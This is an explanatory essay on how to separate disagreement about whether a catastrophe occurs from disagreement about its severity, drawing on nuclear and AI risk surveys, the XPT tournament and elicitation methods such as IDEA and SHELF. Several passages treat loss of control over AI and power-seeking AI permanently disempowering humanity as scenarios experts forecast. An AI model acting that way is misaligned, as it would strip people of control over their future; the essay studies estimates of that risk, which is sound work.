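# Separating disagreement about whether a catastrophic risk occurs from disagreement about its severity

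## The three questions inside a dispute about a catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would do grave harm worldwide, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Human extinction is the extreme case. Scientists, forecasters and government advisers estimate these risks, and their estimates often differ widely. Two people can give different probabilities of extinction because they disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen, how bad it would be, or both, and the two figures alone don't show which.

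Someone who doubts that a nuclear war will start and someone who doubts that a nuclear war could kill everybody may both put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at a fraction of a percent. But different evidence would change their minds, and they would probably spend a safety budget differently. Separating the two doubts takes some vocabulary, most of it from engineering and the philosophy of probability.

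### What a statement of risk contains

Some of the confusion arises because "risk" has several meanings. In a talk to the Society for Risk Analysis, *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), the risk analyst Stan Kaplan recalled that the society, when it was new, set up a committee to define the word, which gave up after four years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings in wide use. A risk can be an unwanted event (lung cancer, for smokers) or the cause of one (smoking). It can also be the event's probability, or its expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity, commonly the number of people killed. The fifth meaning concerns decisions made with known probabilities. So a person who calls AI a greater risk than nuclear war may mean that a disaster is more likely, or that the expected deaths are higher, and a listener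 who assumes the wrong meaning will dispute a claim the speaker didn't make.

He and a colleague had proposed a remedy sixteen years earlier. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An answer to all three makes a triplet (s, p, x), in which s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. The risk is the full list of triplets:

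R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

In a later talk, Kaplan gave a simple example of an entry in such a list. The scenario is a fire or explosion, its likelihood is 0.01%, and its consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, some environmental problems and reputational harm.

A critic can always object that the list omits whatever the analyst failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a residual category for everything else and giving it a probability like any other. They would base that probability partly on the fact that nothing in the category has happened so far. That fact is some evidence for a reactor design with many years of operation, but much weaker evidence for a technology that is only a few years old and still changing.

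### Occurrence, severity and stakes

It helps to regroup the triplet for disputes about catastrophes. *Occurrence* is whether a defined event happens by a stated date. It covers both the scenario and its likelihood, because a probability means little without a defined event. *Severity* is how much harm the event does if it happens, measured in deaths or another stated unit. Both are questions of fact about the future.

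*Stakes* are how much a given amount of harm matters, which is a question of value. Two people might agree that extinction this century has a 1% chance. One counts the loss as some eight billion deaths. The other also counts every later generation that would never live, and so regards the same 1% as a far larger problem. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) observe in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that on many moral views extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involved. Philosophers give different reasons for this conclusion, and some reject it. *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* cites Samuel Scheffler's argument that extinction would remove the future that makes present projects worthwhile, and David Benatar's argument that non-existence is better than existence. Better forecasting cannot resolve the disagreement between these two positions.

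A dispute that looks factual can easily include disagreement about stakes. Kaplan and Garrick described x as a "consequence or evaluation measure", a phrase broad enough to cover both the harm and its importance. Calculating expected deaths also depends on a judgment about stakes, because it gives the last billion deaths the same weight as the first. Someone who rejects that equal weighting may call a risk much bigger than a colleague does, even if the two agree on every forecast.

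### Probability as degree of belief

No one can observe how often humanity dies out in repeated trials, so the probabilities in this field are *credences*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains as strengths of belief. A person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Kaplan and Garrick defined the scale using a lottery basket of a thousand numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has, before drawing a coupon blindfolded from the well-mixed basket, that its number will be 632 or lower. The person can use the same scale for a horse race tomorrow or a war that has never happened.

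Credences depend on what a person knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man who didn't know that people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was very risky. On their account, which follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes, two rational observers with exactly the same information must assign the same probabilities, so a lasting disagreement must come from a difference in information or a mistake in reasoning. Subjective Bayesians instead allow any coherent starting credences, so two well-informed people can go on disagreeing without either having made an error. The subjective view seems closer to how experts disagree about extinction, because direct evidence is so sparse that their conclusions depend heavily on their starting credences, and sharing documents may not resolve the disagreement.

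A *conditional* credence is a credence held on a supposition. To say how likely extinction is given a nuclear war, an expert supposes that the war has happened and asks what would follow. She can have a firm view about whether it would kill everyone even if she puts the chance of war at one in a thousand. This makes it possible to ask about severity separately. An event's *conditional severity* is the probability of a given level of harm, supposing that the event has happened.

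### From catastrophe to extinction

The two factual questions come together in an identity from elementary probability theory:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)

The first factor on the right is the answer about occurrence, and the second is the answer about severity. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 20% chance of happening and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it does, while another gives 2% and 50%. Both put the chance of extinction at 1%, so they would appear to agree in a survey that collected only that figure.

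The identity holds only if extinction is a case of the catastrophe as defined. In full, the calculation has a second term:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe) + P(no catastrophe) × P(extinction given no catastrophe)

The second term is zero if humanity cannot go extinct without the catastrophe occurring, but some definitions of the catastrophe do not guarantee this. Suppose the definition requires a single event that kills a tenth of humanity within five years. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an environmental change that pushes the number of viable offspring below replacement, after which the species could dwindle away over generations. Humanity would then end without any event of the defined kind. If a forecaster takes such a path seriously, the product of her two factors will be less than her probability of extinction.

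The deadline for each question also matters. A nuclear war in 2090 might start a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a lesser disaster might kill the survivors centuries later. Humanity would then be extinct, but not by 2100. If the question about occurrence stops at 2100 and the question about severity has no deadline, multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability that a catastrophe occurs by 2100 and eventually leads to extinction, not the probability of extinction by 2100.

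Analysts can also divide the path to extinction into more than two stages. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use three, and write the probability of extinction as p = c × g × e. Here c is the probability that a threat causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g, and resilience (such as food stores or isolated communities that could rebuild) lowers e. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1, because there is little chance of keeping the damage local once it has struck. People might still lower c by deflecting the asteroid, and e by securing food supplies for the dark years after an impact.

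The three-part version also shows that the two-part version depends on how the analyst defines "catastrophe". g belongs to severity if the word means the initial disaster, but to occurrence if it means a disaster that has already gone global. The analyst's definition can therefore change which question two experts seem to disagree about, even when their beliefs stay the same.

Someone can consistently be concerned that a catastrophe might occur and uncertain whether it would be severe enough to cause human extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research on possible causes, concludes that the likelihood and scale of nuclear war and pandemics strongly justify efforts at prevention, but that it remains unclear how plausible either is as a cause of extinction.

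### Two experts, one expected death toll

Two experts disagree about a future event. Expert A gives it a 1% chance and thinks it would kill 1 billion people. Expert B gives it a 10% chance and thinks it would kill 100 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes each expert is certain of the death toll if the event happens.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 1% | 10% |
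| Deaths if it happens | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Expected deaths | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chance of at least 100 million deaths | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of at least 1 billion deaths | 1% | 0% |

A and B give the same expected number of deaths because they differ by a factor of ten on both occurrence and severity, in opposite directions. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it hides such differences, and preferred to say probability *and* consequence. They proposed replacing the single number with a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great. The last two rows of the table are points on such curves. B's curve is above A's at 100 million deaths and below it at 1 billion, so neither expert gives a higher probability at every level of damage.

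Some analysts accept only a single number, expected value, as a measure of risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines. This is reasonable for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, because losses average out over the years, but losses from a catastrophe that can happen only once cannot average out. Kaplan and Garrick allowed that a decision-maker can reduce a risk curve to one figure by attaching a value to each level of damage, but warned that doing so loses a great deal of information. Paté-Cornell, in a 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution, still characterises risk by both the probability and the consequences of failure scenarios.

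On the face of it, A has more reason to prepare for survival and B has more reason to try to prevent the event. A thinks the event is improbable but ruinous, so shelters, food reserves and recovery plans look attractive. B thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of happening, so prevention could lower the probability by a lot.

Whether that advice is sound depends on which is easier to reduce, the chance of the event or its death toll. Halving either one saves 5 million expected lives on both A's and B's figures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the general point for their three factors. Halving any one of them halves the product, so the useful comparison is how easily people can halve each one. A should favour preparation if a 1% chance is hard to reduce further but many of the billion deaths could be prevented. B should favour prevention if some of the causes behind the 10% chance are fairly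 easy to remove.

Equal *absolute* cuts lead to the opposite conclusion. Taking one percentage point off the probability saves 10 million expected lives by A's figures, since it eliminates the event altogether, and only 1 million by B's. A measure that would save 50 million people during the event saves half a million expected lives by A's figures and 5 million by B's. A government can therefore use the split between A and B to decide which questions to ask about its options, but not to choose among them. With a large enough budget, it will often be best to pay for both kinds of measure, because the cheapest gains from each run out. A government also cannot average the two experts' answers to each question, since the product of the averages is not the 10 million expected deaths on which they agree.

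### Fission, AI and a claim to test

Writers often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) traces how quickly the comparison spread after the release of ChatGPT. Its examples range from a public letter in which leading scientists ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war to proposals for an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper examines how closely the two technologies resemble each other. Witt (2025), in the *New York Times* essay *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, instead compares how far experts agree about the risks. He wrote that physicists concluded within months of the discovery of fission that it could make a bomb, and that epidemiologists agree on the potential for a pandemic and astrophysicists on the risk of an asteroid strike. He saw no such consensus on AI after a decade of debate,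 and asked how to react when "half the field can't agree on what risks are real".

The two halves of the contrast concern different questions. In Witt's telling, the physicists agreed that a bomb was possible, which answers only the question "what can happen?" A physicist could accept that and hold any view about the chance of a nuclear war or how many people would survive one. The AI half is much broader, because a dispute over which risks are "real" may be about possibility, likelihood, severity or all three.

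On a more charitable reading, agreement on the mechanism might allow a field to converge on the rest. People estimating the harm from nuclear weapons can at least start from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI, as Klyman and Piliero note, has not yet caused mass deaths. If this reading is right, experts' forecasts should lie closer together on nuclear catastrophe than on AI catastrophe, and the disagreement over AI should be mostly about whether a catastrophe occurs. Testing either prediction requires asking the same kinds of people the same questions about both dangers, with the event, the date and the level of harm fixed in advance.

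## Defining the event and the scale of harm

When a pollster asks for the probability of a "nuclear catastrophe", one expert may picture a single bomb over a city, while another pictures an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States. Their estimates will differ even if they believe the same things about the world. To find a real disagreement, the pollster has to specify five things in advance: the event, the date by which it must happen, the minimum harm that counts (the *threshold*), the unit of harm, and the rule for attributing the harm to a cause.

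### The event and the threshold

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked nuclear experts and skilled forecasters how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. They called this outcome a nuclear catastrophe. A later article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, apparently about the same survey, calls it "large-scale nuclear war". Either label is fine as long as anyone who quotes the probability also gives the definition.

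This definition includes some of the severity in the event, so a low probability may reflect doubt that a war will happen or doubt that it would be that large. An analyst could separate these doubts more cleanly by defining the event as any use of a nuclear weapon in combat and leaving the whole death toll to the severity question. But that question would then cover everything from one small warhead on a battlefield to the destruction of every major city, a range that is hard to keep in mind when choosing a number.

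Williams and colleagues chose a high threshold because nuclear weapons stand out for their ability to kill on a massive scale within minutes, and because they thought that people discuss how to prevent any use of these weapons much more than how to prevent the worst uses. The best policies for the two aims may differ. A low threshold gives forecasters more precedents to reason from, and they may live to see whether they were right. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, used both kinds of threshold. Experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) forecast catastrophes and extinction, as well as the use of a nuclear weapon that kills more than 1,000 people.

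If the threshold is too low, however, the analyst learns little about the danger at issue, because someone who expects an event that small can hold almost any view about a much larger one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year was 5%, even assuming rapid AI progress.

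### The date and the time window

When a question has no time limit, each respondent has to choose one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on large surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. Each respondent received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2024 preprint prints all three in full, and only one has a time limit, the next 100 years. A respondent who answers 20% to either of the others may mean a 20% chance this century or a 20% chance ever.

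A near date makes a forecast easier to check, but it excludes dangers from technology that does not exist yet. A distant date includes them, but it can also make opponents appear to disagree less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk differed by roughly 20 percentage points in their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median forecasts were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Because both the date and the definition changed, these figures cannot show how much each contributed to the narrowing.

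Many definitions also limit how long the harm may take. The XPT counted a catastrophe only if more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died within it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. The window keeps out slow declines with many causes, but it also excludes some of the worst disasters in history. In the XPT, the five years also had to end before the deadline. If a war broke out late in 2099 and most of its victims starved in 2101, it would probably not count as a catastrophe by 2100.

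### The unit of harm

Deaths are the easiest unit to define. An analyst can set the threshold as a number, which is easy to picture, or as a share of humanity, which keeps its meaning if the population changes before the deadline. But some harms people fear from AI involve few deaths or none, so researchers who want to include them need other units. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's reasons. The researchers classed a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse.

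An either-or threshold like this treats its parts as equally bad, and the implied dollar value of a death varies enormously between thresholds. The Delphi study's threshold of 1 million deaths or $100 billion implies $100,000 per death. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion implies $2 billion per death. A question about AI malfunctions on the forecasting site Metaculus uses 100 deaths or $1 billion, which implies $10 million per death. These ratios affect which kind of harm each forecast is mainly about, though presumably nobody intended them as valuations of a life. An accident that kills 50 people is much easier to imagine than one that costs $100 billion, so the institute's question is mainly about deaths. In the Delphi study, $100 billion is probably easier to reach than 1 million deaths.

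Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, and that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and neglected the others. Two experts who both answered 20% could have been thinking of different events, one of a financial crash and the other of a pandemic. The published scale also has a gap between its "severe" level, which stops at $10 billion, and its "catastrophic" level, which starts above $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls into neither. This may be a misprint.

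### The rule for attributing harm

The XPT's nuclear question counted deaths that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, but for the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons within the previous year. Victims of a nuclear winter counted along with victims of the blasts. An online forecasting question, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems*, instead requires an AI system to be the "primary cause", meaning legally or morally at fault.

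The two rules can give opposite answers. Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus they could not have designed on their own, and the virus kills a billion people. AI caused the catastrophe under the but-for rule, but the terrorists probably did under the fault rule. The but-for rule suits someone who wants to know how much safer the world would be without the technology, while the fault rule is closer to how courts and newspapers assign blame.

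Disagreement about attribution can easily be mistaken for disagreement about risk. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. They attributed a larger share of total catastrophic risk to AI than respondents who rejected that premise. A separate question can isolate attribution. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay asked Metaculus users whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. Their combined answer was 35%, which doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is.

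### Why figures from different surveys don't compare

The definitions in the table differ by more than their wording suggests. The third column gives the smallest number of deaths that would satisfy each one.

| Source | Harm that counts | Fewest deaths that qualify | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | About 800 million | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
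| XPT, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Nearly everyone | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Williams and colleagues | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years | 10 million | 2045 |
| Saeri and colleagues | For example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | None, if the harm is financial or intangible | Late 2030 |
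| Grace and colleagues | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None, if humanity is disempowered | None in two wordings, 100 years in the other |

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. That is at least sixty times the forecasting-tournament estimates the paper cites for comparison, which run from 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues warn against comparing these figures, because their definition of "catastrophic" is much more lenient. Correcting only for the number of deaths would not make the estimates comparable, because the surveys also differ in their other units of harm, their respondents and the year they were conducted.

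Converting everything to a yearly rate does not help much either. Williams and colleagues did this for earlier nuclear surveys. If p is the probability over n years and the yearly risk r stays constant, then

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

A 2005 survey gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. The XPT experts' forecast for 2030 works out to 0.11% a year, but it is for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, while the survey's figure is for any nuclear attack. Converting both to annual probabilities accounts for the different time periods, but the remaining twentyfold gap is still between forecasts of different events.

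If one event is a special case of another, it cannot be the more likely of the two. Anyone who gives a 3% chance that nuclear weapons will kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period by 2045 must give at least 3% to Williams and colleagues' event, which requires only 10 million deaths. The same applies to Grace and colleagues' three wordings. Extinction or disempowerment *because humans cannot control AI systems* is a special case of extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. Yet 51% of the people who got the narrower wording gave it at least a 10% chance, against 47% for the broader one. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the gap is small enough to be chance. Naming a mechanism may also make an outcome easier to imagine.

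### Doom, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

People who follow AI often give estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but a footnote quotes a broader definition from Wikipedia, "existentially catastrophic outcomes". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists three researchers who give estimates of about 20% for different events. Yoshua Bengio's estimate is for AI turning out "catastrophic", Victoria Krakovna's is for her own death from AI before 2100, and Paul Christiano's is for most humans dying within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

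Christiano also gave a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. Either figure could be quoted as his p(doom), and they differ by 26 points only because they define doom differently. Neither is tied to a calendar date, so comparing them with Krakovna's figure would also require Christiano's forecast of when such AI will arrive.

The missing 26 points include futures in which most people survive but have lost control of what happens next. Combining such futures with extinction hides a disagreement about severity. Two researchers might both answer 10% to the AI Impacts question, one because she gives extinction 9% and disempowerment without extinction 1%, and the other because he gives extinction 1% and disempowerment without extinction 9%. The second researcher might not even think disempowerment is so bad. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking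 AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), takes it as a premise that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. But he grants that someone optimistic about the future AI systems would create could see the loss as much smaller.

Whether an event counts as an "existential catastrophe" therefore depends on what is at stake as well as on what happens. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects the simple definition of the term as human extinction, partly because humanity will inevitably die out at some point, and extinction after a billion good years is hardly the same calamity as extinction in 2050. Other definitions refer to the loss of humanity's potential, which also needs defining. One proposal that Carlsmith discusses measures potential by the best future still open. He objects that a wonderful future is "open" to a totalitarian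 regime that could choose it but never will, just as jumping out of a window is open to him. By that measure, a permanent tyranny might not count as a catastrophe. Forecasters cannot estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe until these questions are settled, so it is better to ask them separately about extinction and about a concretely described loss of control.

The word "concern" can reflect both how likely an event is and how severe it would be. Grace and colleagues found that 86% of the researchers they surveyed thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73% for AI helping dangerous groups to make tools such as engineered viruses. They note that a scenario might worry people because it is disastrous or because it is likely, and that their results cannot separate the two. The higher figure therefore does not show that the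 researchers thought false information would do more harm.

### Whether anyone acts to prevent it

Another objection to p(doom) on the same page of Yudkowsky and Soares's site is that a high figure is ambiguous. A person may give one because they think the world mostly cannot prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. If most people mean that the world won't prevent it and everyone hears that it can't, high figures could become self-fulfilling, according to the page.

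The objection is sound, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that A and B both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%. A thinks that an international treaty would make no difference. B thinks that the chance is 10% with a treaty and 40% without one, and that there is a one-in-three chance of a treaty:

P(catastrophe) = 1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 40% = 30%

B has a strong reason to campaign for the treaty and A has none. The remedy is to ask for the probability under each of several stated responses and the probability of each response.

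It is difficult to describe a response to a risk well. Saeri and colleagues asked about two scenarios, "business as usual" and one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. They kept the description short because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored the experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear even to them. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. Williams and colleagues instead described 23 nuclear policies. Each participant assessed nine of them, and the median participant spent nine hours on the project's two surveys.

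The word "if" is also ambiguous. News that Russia and the United States had signed an arms control agreement would lower many people's estimate of the risk for two reasons. The agreement might limit the number of weapons, and signing it would suggest better relations. Williams and colleagues told participants to count only the first reason, since a government choosing a policy wants to know what the policy would *cause*. B's sum has to include both, because it averages over the worlds in which a treaty does and does not exist. Analysts should specify which kind of answer they want, because using one kind for the other purpose gives the wrong result.

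### A specimen pair of questions

The following pair covers nuclear war. With a different cause and attribution rule, the same form would serve for AI.

> **Occurrence.** What is the probability that nuclear weapons cause the deaths of more than 10 million people within some five-year period that begins after 1 January 2027 and ends by 31 December 2100?
>
> **Conditional severity.** If this happens, what is the probability that, as a result, fewer than 5,000 people are alive at some time before the end of 2100?

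For both questions, deaths from a later famine or collapse count if they would not have happened without the nuclear weapons. Forecasters should not assume a particular policy, but should allow for whatever they expect governments to do. To separate "can't" from "won't", the analyst would ask both questions again with a stated policy in place.

An analyst can multiply the two answers because both questions have the same deadline and nuclear weapons could hardly reduce humanity to 5,000 people without causing the first event. The figure of 5,000 comes from the XPT and avoids arguments about a few scattered survivors. A forecaster who thinks 5,000 people could repopulate the planet is forecasting something less final than extinction.

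To test the wording, the analyst can describe some hypothetical futures in full and ask several people how they would answer each question for each future. If they disagree even when given all the facts, the question is badly worded.

| Invented future | Occurrence | Conditional severity |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist bomb kills 300,000 people in 2035 | No | Does not arise |
| A war in 2060 kills 6 million people at once, and famine kills half a million a year for ten years | No: 11 million die, but fewer than 10 million in any five years | Does not arise |
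| A war in December 2100 kills 1 million people, and 100 million starve in 2101 | No | Does not arise |
| A war in 2050 kills 2 billion people, and an engineered plague kills the survivors in 2080 | Yes | Disputed |

The phrase "as a result" is ambiguous in the last row. Some readers will say that the war caused the extinction by destroying the hospitals and laboratories that could have stopped the plague, and others that the plague would have killed everyone anyway. It is better to keep the phrase and add that extinction counts only if people would have survived the later disaster had there been no war. If the phrase were deleted, any extinction that follows a nuclear war would count, and an expert who expects AI to destroy humanity this century would have to give nuclear war a high conditional severity for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. The XPT left disputed cases to a panel of experts,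 but no panel will be available to rule on an extinction, so forecasters have to agree on the rule before they answer.

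## Asking how likely the event is

Once the experts agree on what a question means, an analyst can start collecting answers. In most procedures each expert makes a private estimate, writes down her reasons, reads what the others have written and revises her figure. The analyst then combines the results.

### From private estimates to one figure

Suppose five experts answer the example question about whether nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people by the end of 2100. Their first estimates are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. Each expert makes this estimate privately, because people who hear someone else's number tend to stay close to it.

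The experts then explain their estimates in writing. The one who said 30% had counted any use of a nuclear weapon, and she lowers her estimate to 12% when a colleague points this out. The one who said 1% was thinking of the next ten years. A risk of 1% a decade comes to about 7% by 2100, so he raises his estimate to 7%. The others keep theirs. The highest estimate is now six times the lowest, down from thirty times, although nobody has changed their mind about the world. The estimates run from 2% to 12%. The experts submit their revised figures privately too, so that no one has to back down in front of the group. The analyst might report the median, which has risen from 5% to 7%, or the mean, which has fallen from 9.6% to 7.2%.

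Real disagreements are harder to resolve. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the 169 forecasters in the XPT deliberated in four stages over four months and could win money for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy. Few of them changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with the institute's research director, who followed the arguments as they happened. Some made no progress. An expert would cite the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Other exchanges worked better, usually when someone pointed out a fact the other person had overlooked.

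Forecasts moved most clearly on extinction from AI by 2100, where the experts' figure fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger put little weight on the change, partly because news about AI safety during the tournament might have caused it.

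Several participants blamed the format. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by then. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. One commenter gave the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the final expert figures come from only the half or so who stayed. Analysts should therefore report the first private estimates along with the final ones.

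### IDEA, SHELF and the classical model

Three of the best-known tested procedures for eliciting expert judgment are the IDEA protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) and Roger Cooke's classical model. They differ mainly in how they turn many opinions into one.

IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is similar to the example above. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible figures and a best guess. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion to share evidence and clear up misreadings, not to reach agreement. The experts then answer again in private, and the analyst usually averages the second set of best guesses.

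SHELF also begins with private judgments, which the experts base on a shared dossier of evidence. The group then discusses them and has to settle on a single answer. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. An expert can accept the answer as a fair summary without giving up her own view.

Cooke's model tests experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value. Over twenty questions, about eighteen true values should fall inside her ranges, and if only eight do, she is badly overconfident. The analyst gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the true value about as often as they claimed. Experts who do very badly on the test can get a weight of zero.

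| | IDEA | SHELF | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Between two private rounds | Until the group settles on an answer | Not required |
| Final figure | Average, usually with equal weights | Agreed by the group | Average, weighted by test results |
| If the event has no test questions | Keeps equal weights | No change | Borrows questions from nearby subjects |

There has never been a nuclear war that killed more than 10 million people, or a human extinction, so analysts can't write test questions from past cases. This doesn't affect SHELF, and it hardly affects IDEA, which can use test results but doesn't need them. An analyst using Cooke's model has to test the experts on related questions, such as how many warheads a country dismantled last year or how far harvests fell after a large volcanic eruption. She then assumes that experts who do well on those questions will also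 be good at judging the chance of a nuclear war. This is a big assumption, and she can't check it without waiting to see what happens.

IDEA seems the best fit for finding out why experts disagree. Its discussion removes accidental differences, and its second round records the ones that remain. SHELF produces an agreed answer, so the analyst would have to go back to the private judgments from the start of the session to see the disagreement. The classical model keeps each expert's answers separate, but without a discussion nobody may notice that one of them misread the question.

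### Very small probabilities

All three procedures assume that an expert can turn a belief into a number, which is much harder when the number is close to zero. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that psychologists have long known that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. People give an unlikely event too much weight when a question draws attention to it and may ignore it otherwise.

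A survey that accompanied the XPT shows how unstable such estimates can be. The organisers asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The organisers then gave people from the same sample a different form, which listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X".

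| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The two columns are unlikely to measure the same opinion. The organisers had changed both the number format and the list of examples, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a further survey that left out the rarest examples, in which several respondents picked the lowest number on the new list. They may have been using the available options to say "very unlikely", in which case neither of their answers should be treated as a credence and multiplied by other numbers.

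People who answer in percentages can have the same difficulty. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she was an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at perhaps 15%. Many people think of 15% as low because they usually see percentages used for things like rain and elections.

Examples can also raise estimates. When Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die of a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. This is only one case, and Karger said he did not know whether examples help on average. Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment to test different formats on questions with known answers. Early results from a few hundred people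 suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts.

As of that interview in 2024, nobody had tried the second form on the superforecasters or the experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that an effect much smaller than a six-figure factor could still be large. Even a factor of 1,000 would lower the superforecasters' 0.38% to roughly 1 in 260,000.

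An analyst who gives respondents examples of known risks should state those risks over the same period as the question. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million, but that figure is for a single year. Over the 78 years from the XPT to 2100, the risk is about 1 in 100,000. Respondents who compared the yearly figure with the chance of extinction by 2100 would have a reference point about eighty times too low.

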